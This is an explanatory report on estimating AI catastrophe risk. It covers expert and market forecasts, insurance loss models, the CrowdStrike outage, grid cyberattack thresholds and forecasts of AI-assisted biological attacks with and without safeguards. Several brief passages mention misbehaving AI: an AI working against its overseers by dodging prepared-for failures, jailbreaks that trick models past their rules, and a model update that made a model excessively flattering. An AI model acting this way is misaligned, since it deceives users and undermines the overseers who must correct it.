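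The study therefore measures how much experts believe could be gained from moderate action, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on safety testing, emergency exercises or backup power.

### Why the two surveys give such different numbers

The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030, although its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher. If both groups were estimating the same kind of thing, at least one would be badly wrong.

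The surveys probably differ most in what they counted as harm. LEAP asked about a single event and counted only deaths and damage. The Delphi panel rated all the harm a risk might cause over five years, across ten categories. Its top level includes a total surveillance state and authoritarian lock-in, neither of which requires any deaths. LEAP covered political harm in a separate question. Assuming rapid AI progress, its experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

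Gradual economic losses could also reach the Delphi study's top level. One panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, called the question "severely flawed" because unemployment had already caused substantial harm. If 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the loss is $10 million, even if society as a whole is better off. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which meets the definition of catastrophe. Small crimes also add up. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, AI would cause $100 billion of harm over five years if it were responsible for only 4% of that.

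It is also unclear whether panellists counted the total harm or only the harm that AI added. One of them raised this problem, citing a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients. As a result, those patients miss out on transplants and may die waiting. How many deaths to blame on the formula depends on whether they would otherwise have had a better test or no test.

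Another difference is that LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Suppose six out of ten experts give a 5% chance of catastrophe, three give 30% and one gives 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the medians could be well below the published means. The study's data are public, so other researchers could check this.

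Asking people to divide 100 points among five severity levels may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no strong view might spread the points evenly, which would give catastrophe 20%. The panel's answers were not simply an even split, since that would give an average severity of 3 and the top risks scored about 3.5. But people might give a much lower number if asked only for the chance of more than a million deaths.

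The panels also differed. LEAP's experts include economists and computer scientists who don't specialise in AI risk. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered through a public form, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that in earlier research experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. In LEAP, however, superforecasters gave the major harm event a higher probability than experts did.

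The LEAP forecast is more useful for emergency planning because it concerns an event with countable deaths and damage. The Delphi results are better for comparing risks. The 21.5% is not the chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

### Why 18 risks at 10% do not add up to 85%

A reader who sees 18 risks with a 10% chance of catastrophe might want to know the chance of at least one. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the answer would be:

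1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall chance in this way. They didn't ask for the joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

One reason is that the categories overlap. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, the attack could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The risks also share causes. A race between companies could weaken testing, which could make cyberattacks, misalignment and security failures all more likely.

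A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether the risks are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world manages AI badly. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20%, compared with about 85% if the risks were independent.

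The average number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both cases. With independent risks, they usually come one or two at a time. In the correlated example, there are usually none, but a badly managed world suffers about nine within five years. Correlation therefore makes disaster less likely but much harder to cope with, because emergency services, insurers and foreign governments would face several crises at once. Plans that rely on help from an unaffected sector or country could then fail.

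### Forecasting sites and prediction markets

Public forecasts tend to be higher than LEAP's. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. They gave a 40% chance to one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. At about the same time, traders on Manifold put the chance of an AI incident costing $1 billion or killing 100 people at 54% by 2028 and 71% by 2030.

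The lower financial threshold could explain why the 80% is so far above LEAP's 16%, since a software failure could easily cost $1 billion without killing anyone. But it can't explain why the 40% is also higher. Any malfunction that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion would also count as LEAP's event, which includes misuse as well. To be consistent, a forecaster who believed the 40% would have to give LEAP's event a probability of at least 40% by the end of 2031. The two groups therefore disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be, in addition to using different definitions.

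The public forecasts may be out of date and some have few participants, which are reasons to give them less weight. The 80% figure was the same in January 2025, when Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had 136 forecasters, whose middle estimates ran from 67% to 85%. It didn't change in nine months of rapid AI development, which may mean that few people are updating it. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* had only 26 traders and showed a 25% chance of an incident costing more than $100 million during the year.

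Thin markets can also produce inconsistent forecasts. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that traders had put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56%, and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The second figure cannot be lower, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. The post also records a 32% forecast for a disaster before 2030 with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, thresholds close to the Delphi study's. This is higher than the Delphi panel's figure for any of the five most severe risks, but the forecast is old and covers AI as a whole rather than a single risk.

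Forecasts like these could trigger preparations before a disaster happens. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that donors promise money and release it when a trusted forecast reaches a set probability, such as 5%, 50% or 75%. A donor might promise $100 million for defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, even if they don't believe such an attack will happen.

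It is hard to choose which forecast to trust. If a donor had set the trigger for releasing money at a 25% chance of a major AI disaster by the end of 2031, Metaculus's 40% forecast would already have met it, but the 16% implied by LEAP's experts would not. Tying money to a forecast also gives people a reason to manipulate it, which would not be hard in a market with 26 traders. A large panel with published methods would be harder to influence, but it might not be asked the same question again for a year or more, and a fast-moving threat could arrive in that time.

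## Estimating losses from events that have never happened

Expert surveys can give a probability that AI will cause a disaster, but governments and insurers also need to know how much the disaster would cost. Because there are few or no past losses to average, analysts use losses from similar events, ask underwriters (who assess and price risks for insurers) to estimate the losses in detailed scenarios, or start from a given loss and work out what would have to happen to cause it.

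### A random number of random losses

Insurers often model total losses with a compound Poisson process, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply to catastrophes involving advanced AI:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

- t is the length of the period, in years.
- N(t) is the number of events in the period. It follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λt, where λ is the yearly rate.
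- Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each event, drawn independently from one distribution of severities, G.
- X(t) is the total loss.

If the average severity is μ, the average total is λtμ, which is the simple expected-loss formula again. The model also gives the variance of the total, which is λt times the average of Z².

The spread matters to an insurer. Suppose one insurer covers about 100 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, and another covers a $10 billion disaster that happens once a century on average. Both expect to pay $100 million a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly total varies, is $10 million for the first insurer and $1 billion for the second. The first could cover its losses in almost any year with $150 million, but the second needs $10 billion on hand to cover the disaster.

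An analyst has to know G to use the model, but for an AI failure that has never happened, there are no past losses to estimate G from.

### Borrowing losses from a similar process

One answer is to start with losses from something similar that doesn't involve AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that installs AI-driven robots to pick goods from its shelves. The analyst takes the distribution of picking times for older machines as a "lookalike", then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

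F_AI(z) = (1 − ε) F_old(z) + ε F_tail(z)

Each F gives the probability that an outcome is no larger than z. The same method works for money. Perrier draws the extreme failures from a generalised Pareto distribution, which Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, describes as standard for catastrophe modelling. It is popular because losses above a high threshold tend to follow it approximately, whatever the distribution of smaller losses looks like. The chance that an extreme loss exceeds z is:

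P(Z > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the general size of the losses, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as that loss increases. The average loss is the area under the curve of that chance plotted against loss size, which is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. When ξ is 1 or above, the curve falls so slowly that the average loss is infinite.

Suppose each incident has a 0.1% chance of being extreme, and the scale is $100 million:

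| Shape ξ | Median extreme loss | Chance that an extreme loss exceeds $1 billion | Average extreme loss | Added to the average loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $83 million | 2.8% | $200 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.9 | $96 million | 7.7% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| 1.0 | $100 million | 9.1% | Infinite | Infinite |

The median barely changes down the table, while the average rises from $200 million to infinity. An analyst who had seen a handful of extreme losses could easily fit any of the three shapes to them, and collecting even that many would take thousands of incidents. So data help least with the part of the estimate that matters most. Perrier suggests that experts first choose ε and ξ by judgement, then revise them as records of AI failures build up.

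When the curve has an infinite average, the estimated average loss depends on where the analyst cuts the curve off. Real losses have a limit because the world contains a finite amount to destroy. At a shape of 1, the tail adds $0.7 million per incident if no loss can exceed $100 billion, and $1.2 million if the ceiling is $10 trillion.

Perrier also describes a simpler method, which is to assume that the AI system fails exactly as the old one did and refit the distribution as new data arrive. This works well for common failures, but it could mislead people about rare ones for years, because the data will show no tail until the first extreme loss.

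The choice of risk measure can also hide the tail. Banks and insurers often use value at risk, the loss they expect not to exceed in, say, 99% of cases. Extreme failures in this example happen in 0.1% of cases, so including them would barely change the 99% figure. They have a larger effect on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, adding about $20 million at a shape of 0.5 and $100 million at 0.9.

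### Scenario writers and underwriters

A lookalike helps only if someone has thought of the failure in the first place. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on records see only the first group. The paper proposes a routine for moving events out of the third group and into the second:

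1. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what, where and in what order.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The organisers combine these figures with estimates for events that have happened, publish the result and start again with a new scenario.

In the paper's model, an analyst who doesn't write scenarios still has some chance π of taking an imagined catastrophe into account. If the catastrophe has a yearly rate λ and an average cost μ, that analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by (1 − π)λμ on average. For example, a catastrophe with a yearly rate of 2% and an average cost of $5 billion adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a 30% chance of considering it will underestimate the expected loss by an average of $70 million a year.

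Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and it follows almost directly that each new scenario improves the estimate. If underwriters consistently overestimate losses from dramatic scenarios, adding more scenarios could make the estimate worse.

This danger is the main reason for keeping the two groups apart. People who spend weeks working out how a catastrophe might unfold may start to find it likely. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can accept the story as told and still give it a rate close to zero. In the model, the separation helps if the underwriters' errors about the rate shrink as the imagined loss grows, which is a hard condition to meet. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, a yearly chance of 0.001% gives an expected loss of $100 million a year and a chance of 0.1% gives $10 billion, and no record can show which is right.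 If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, one scenario could push the total high enough for a regulator to delay or ban a technology. Carpenter and colleagues find this more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute its effect.

Some evidence suggests that underwriters can price a hazard with little history. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found this to be the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. But the insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, and a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI system does.

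The proposal also has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism coverage so abruptly that major construction projects stopped and commercial aircraft stayed on the ground until the government intervened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers now have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The 2024 exercise described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers estimated the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims within the affected area.

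Such detail lets an insurer look up which of its customers are inside the zone. An AI scenario would need equivalents, such as which model fails, how many companies depend on it and for how many days. But the terrorism exercise mainly collects loss estimates, so it is a precedent for estimating severity, not frequency. Detail makes frequency harder to judge, because a bomb on one particular corner at 11 a.m. has practically no chance of happening exactly as written. The estimated rate therefore depends on how many similar attacks the underwriters decide the scenario represents.

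Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, though one newly discovered flaw could lead to a series of attacks. Criminals could learn from published scenarios. An AI system working against its overseers might avoid the failures they had prepared for. That is a reason to keep some scenarios secret, but secrecy would make it harder to pool knowledge. A long list of imagined disasters could also make analysts too confident that it covers everything important. Nobody has yet run the full process for AI, so its value is untested.

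Emergency planners might find the scenarios useful even if the prices are wrong. The paper recommends that a scenario include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe or reduced the loss. A planner can prepare for that moment without knowing whether the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Losses from a hypothetical scenario are easier to estimate when there is a real event to compare it with. For the failure of a widely shared AI system, the best comparison is an ordinary software fault. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures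 and banks lost access to their systems.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the whole United States. These figures cover different groups of victims, but such a large gap for an event that did happen suggests that estimates for events that have never happened are very rough.

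CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so computers that were switched off during that time were unaffected. The fault also left customers' data intact. But withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed, because they could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file, sometimes after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike said that 97% of the affected systems were back online by 25 July, six days after the failure.

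Recovery times varied among companies hit by the same fault. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at around $500 million, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and Microsoft blamed Delta's older systems. Whoever was right, each company's losses depended heavily on how its systems were set up beforehand.

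A faulty AI model might be quicker to fix. Most companies use AI models that run on the provider's computers, so the provider can restore an earlier version for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in 2025, about a week after an update made one of its models excessively flattering. However, restoring the old model would not recover files an AI agent had deleted or money it had sent, so the CrowdStrike figures could be too low for such failures.

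### What a $100 billion attack on the grid would take

Both expert surveys used $100 billion as a threshold for great harm. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that to reach that threshold, an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $143 each.

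Every recorded cyberattack on a power grid has been more than about 10,000 times smaller than this. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, which was a serious attack, but on only one plant.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make the larger attack possible. The main constraint is organisational, since attackers would need to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. AI might eventually take over much of that coordination, but GovAI argues that a system able to do this for unskilled attackers would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside wartime.

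For these reasons, the study advises against using the $100 billion grid attack as a trigger for costly safeguards designed around that one scenario. It describes a $10 billion attack as much easier to carry out and a more useful threshold. Losses of that size have already happened. Another GovAI report estimates that two self-spreading programs released in 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) in damage, and that worse versions of either could plausibly have reached $100 billion. Luck limited WannaCry's damage more than preparation did, since the program stopped after seven hours only because its code happened to contain an off switch.

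An older estimate shows how much the assumptions matter. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge studied an imaginary cyberattack that blacked out 15 states and Washington, D.C. SecurityWeek reports that the attack in this scenario affected 93 million people and cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. That is at least $2,600 per person, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's scenario. Different assumptions about how long the power stays off and which knock-on losses to count could explain much of the difference.

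Fortune (2015) puts the insured loss at more than $71 billion and the frequency at once every 200 years on average. At that rate, insurers would need to collect at least $355 million a year to cover the expected loss. Eleven years without such an attack are too few to check that rate.

### What insurers cover in 2026

A company's cyber or liability policy may have to pay for an AI agent's mistake even if the policy never mentions AI, because its wording doesn't exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, so insurers had not charged specifically for most of the risk.

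Many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general business liability cover, and several large companies have filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms submitted so far. Customers with these exclusions must bear the losses themselves or buy separate cover.

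A few specialist insurers sell that separate cover, either added to a cyber policy or on its own. It can pay for losses from invented answers, leaked data or copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues say that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much, and that insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market growing.

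A low limit makes sense for an insurer when nobody knows the shape of the tail. With the losses in the earlier table, an insurer with a $50 million limit would expect to pay about $40 million per extreme event at all three shapes. The limit removes nearly all of the insurer's uncertainty about the tail by leaving the rest of the loss with the customer, whose share would average $960 million at a shape of 0.9.

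AI incidents may also be becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest claims seem to be growing. In a well-known case from 2022, an airline chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over AI-generated statements that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

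The largest losses would tend to grow even if AI failures were no more severe than before. Incidents quadrupled over those two years, and more draws from the same distribution tend to produce a larger maximum. With a shape parameter of 0.5, four times as many incidents would roughly double the largest loss. The jump from a refund to a multimillion-dollar lawsuit is much greater than a doubling, but a few prominent cases are weak evidence of a trend.

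To set a price, an insurer usually adds a margin to the expected loss and a further charge for the worst cases. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a formula of this kind:

premium = (1 + a) × E[L] + b × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected loss, and CVaR₉₅, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses a and b. Suppose one customer has a 50% chance of losing $20,000 and another has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Each has an expected loss of $10,000, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $20,000 for the first and $200,000 for the second. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, the premiums are $13,000 and $22,000.

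Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should base the price of covering an AI agent on the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions, because a model that is harmless in a test environment can cause ruinous losses in a bank. In a simulated portfolio, pricing this way cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The researchers wrote the rules that determined the simulated losses, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict real claims, for which there is still very little history.

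An accurate premium changes who pays for a loss without reducing it. The researchers also used the same information to decide when an agent should pause for human review or work in an isolated environment, which cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% across 1,000 records of coding work. Insurance therefore reduces harm mainly when the insurer requires such controls as a condition of cover or rewards them with a lower premium.

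### Why correlated losses trouble insurers

Insurance normally works because bad luck averages out. If each policy's yearly claims vary by $20,000 and the claims are independent, the average over 10,000 policies varies by only $200. Correlated losses don't average out in this way. Xu and colleagues show that, when a common failure has probability q, the variance of the average claim never falls below a fixed amount, however many policies the insurer sells:

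q(1 − q) × D²

D is the difference between the average claim in a year with the common failure and in a year without it. Suppose a shared AI model has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the average claim per policy is $1,000 in a normal year and $500,000 in a year when the model fails. The expected claim is then $5,990 per policy, but the standard deviation of the average claim is about $50,000, even with a million policies. An insurer that charged the expected claim as its premium would owe 83 years' worth of premiums in a year when the model failed.

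AI could cause such a year in several ways. Trout and colleagues report that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. Many developers keep a second provider's model in reserve, which should limit the damage from a simple outage but would not help against a flaw common to all the models. A court ruling that widened liability could raise the cost of thousands of claims at once. Agents from different companies could also set off feedback loops, much as automated trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

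Insurers currently respond by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures that begin with the model provider. This exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent wipes a customer database, the insurer has to establish whether the model was defective or the customer had set it up badly, which may be impossible without detailed logs. Policies also have to define what counts as a single event. After the 2001 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. It is even less clear how many events to count when one model makes a thousand similar errors over a month.

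Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. On their figures, the CrowdStrike outage probably cost less than $50 billion, while GovAI's grid attack scenario would cost $100 billion. They propose that AI developers form a mutual insurance fund, with governments covering the largest losses. Without such an agreement, a government would have to decide during the emergency who gets compensation and how much.

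## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attack with and without safeguards

An epidemic started with AI's help could cost far more than $50 billion, the level above which private insurers expect to offer almost no cover. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this lack of data with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of incident records. Forecasters of biological attacks also have to judge safeguards that no attacker has yet tested.

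### A yearly risk of 0.3%, or 1.5% with expert-level AI

The most detailed forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

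Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without assumptions about AI and then in 13 scenarios where AI showed a particular biological skill in early 2026. The median expert estimate was 0.3% without assumptions and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Several other skills raised the estimate by a similar amount, and superforecasters gave similar answers. If these yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower estimate and 14% at the higher one.

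The 0.3% may include accidental laboratory leaks, which the institute counted as "human-caused" in a later survey. Better screening of customers or chatbots would do little to prevent such leaks.

### AI passed the virology test years earlier than expected

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Most participants in the institute's survey expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

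Scores have risen since then. In June 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator that helped create the test, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model scored about 54%, higher than any human expert who has taken the test.

AI has now met the forecast's condition, so the forecast, taken literally, puts the yearly risk at 1.5%. But an expert who believed the result was at least five years away, when asked to imagine it happening next year, may have pictured a world in which AI had also become far more useful at the laboratory bench. If the test was just easier for AI than the experts thought, a pass is weaker evidence of danger than they assumed.

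A second survey fits this explanation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The two surveys used different panels, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that informed people did not treat the test result as a fivefold increase in risk. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

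### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The second survey accompanied an experiment on whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

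Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

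Before seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. The earlier panel had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, which lowers the risk estimate, while this panel overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory, which raises it.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

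Forecasters also estimated what they would consider the risk to be after a future trial with newer models. If a quarter of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, very close to the first panel's estimate of 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two groups seem to agree fairly well on how much risk a given level of novice skill would create. Forecasters have been much less reliable at predicting when AI will provide that skill.

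Forecasters expect slow progress, from 7% of AI users succeeding in a repeat of the trial in 2026 to 11% in 2030. Their record on the virology test gives reason to doubt this. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and repeating it with current models would be more informative than another written test. The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who start with the practical skills that the novices lacked.

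An estimate of 0.2% or 0.3% is more defensible than 1.5% for mid-2025 models. The risk from today's models could be higher, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

### What the safeguard forecast assumes

The first panel also forecast the effect of safeguards. Its members assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which raised the median expert's yearly risk to 1.25%. They then added two sets of measures:

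- Developers keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download them and remove the protections, and also guard against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.
- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

With both in place, the median fell to 0.4%. The share of the added risk that the measures removed is:

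(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 89%

The total risk fell by less, about 68%, because the experts did not expect the measures to reduce the initial 0.3% risk.

The 89% is the experts' estimate of what safeguards would achieve. Measuring the effect would require comparing attacks, or at least serious attempts, with and without the safeguards, and there have been almost none. The experts also had to assume that the measures were in force, which probably led them to imagine rules that people mostly obey. And an expert who had just given a baseline of 0.3% had an obvious number to return to when asked to assume the safeguards were in place.

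The forecast is still useful because it shows that people who know the field think policy can reduce the danger. However, the conditions it describes are quite different from today's. Developers continue to release models that anyone can download, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on advanced models as mostly voluntary.

Safeguards also vary in quality. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only to a limited set of trusted organisations, refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. A refusal rate can't be converted directly into a reduction in attacks, because a determined user may rephrase the question or turn to another model, while a less determined one may give up after the first refusal.

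### GovAI's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year

A second approach builds the risk up from its parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, considers only individuals or very small groups acting alone. The model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of scientific training
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
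3. the share of those who could carry out an attack without being caught or stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does

For steps with no historical record, Righetti uses reference classes, which are similar events that do have one. For example, the range of possible death tolls comes from natural pandemics. Many of the remaining estimates rely on expert judgement.

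The baseline is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance rises sevenfold, to about 1.0%. The chance rises by less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

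The increase corresponds to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing by the added frequency gives the average severity:

12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

Righetti's own central assumption is 2.5 million deaths. The gap probably exists because the headline results are medians from a simulation, and a few very large outcomes raise an average much more than a median.

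At $8.75 million per death, a value that the American government uses in cost-benefit analysis, the 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year. A single epidemic of average size would be equivalent to about $12 trillion.

Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance with AI help is very wide, running from 0.15% to 13%. Its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, in which AI help raises the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

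The similarity between GovAI's estimates (0.15% and 1.0%) and the institute's (0.3% and 1.5%) is less reassuring than it looks, because they describe different events and are not independent. Righetti sets a lower threshold for deaths, which should raise the estimate, but leaves out states, larger groups and accidents, which should lower it. Righetti also used data from the institute's survey, and the institute helped run the review.

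Righetti's scenario also requires a trial in which AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, a result nobody has found. In Hong's trial, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. The top of that trial's 95% interval corresponds to 2.62 times as many successes with AI, or a success rate of about 17% compared with 6.6% without it. A 10-point gain is therefore just within the interval, although the trial's tasks and time limit differed from those in Righetti's scenario.

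### The state of DNA screening in late 2026

Screening DNA orders and building safeguards into AI models both aim to prevent attacks, and screening is the older practice. Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order, and a supplier can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying.

U.S. guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework issued in 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump rescinded the order behind that framework in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether a replacement existed.

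The White House issued a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of genetic code, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems by trying to defeat them, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

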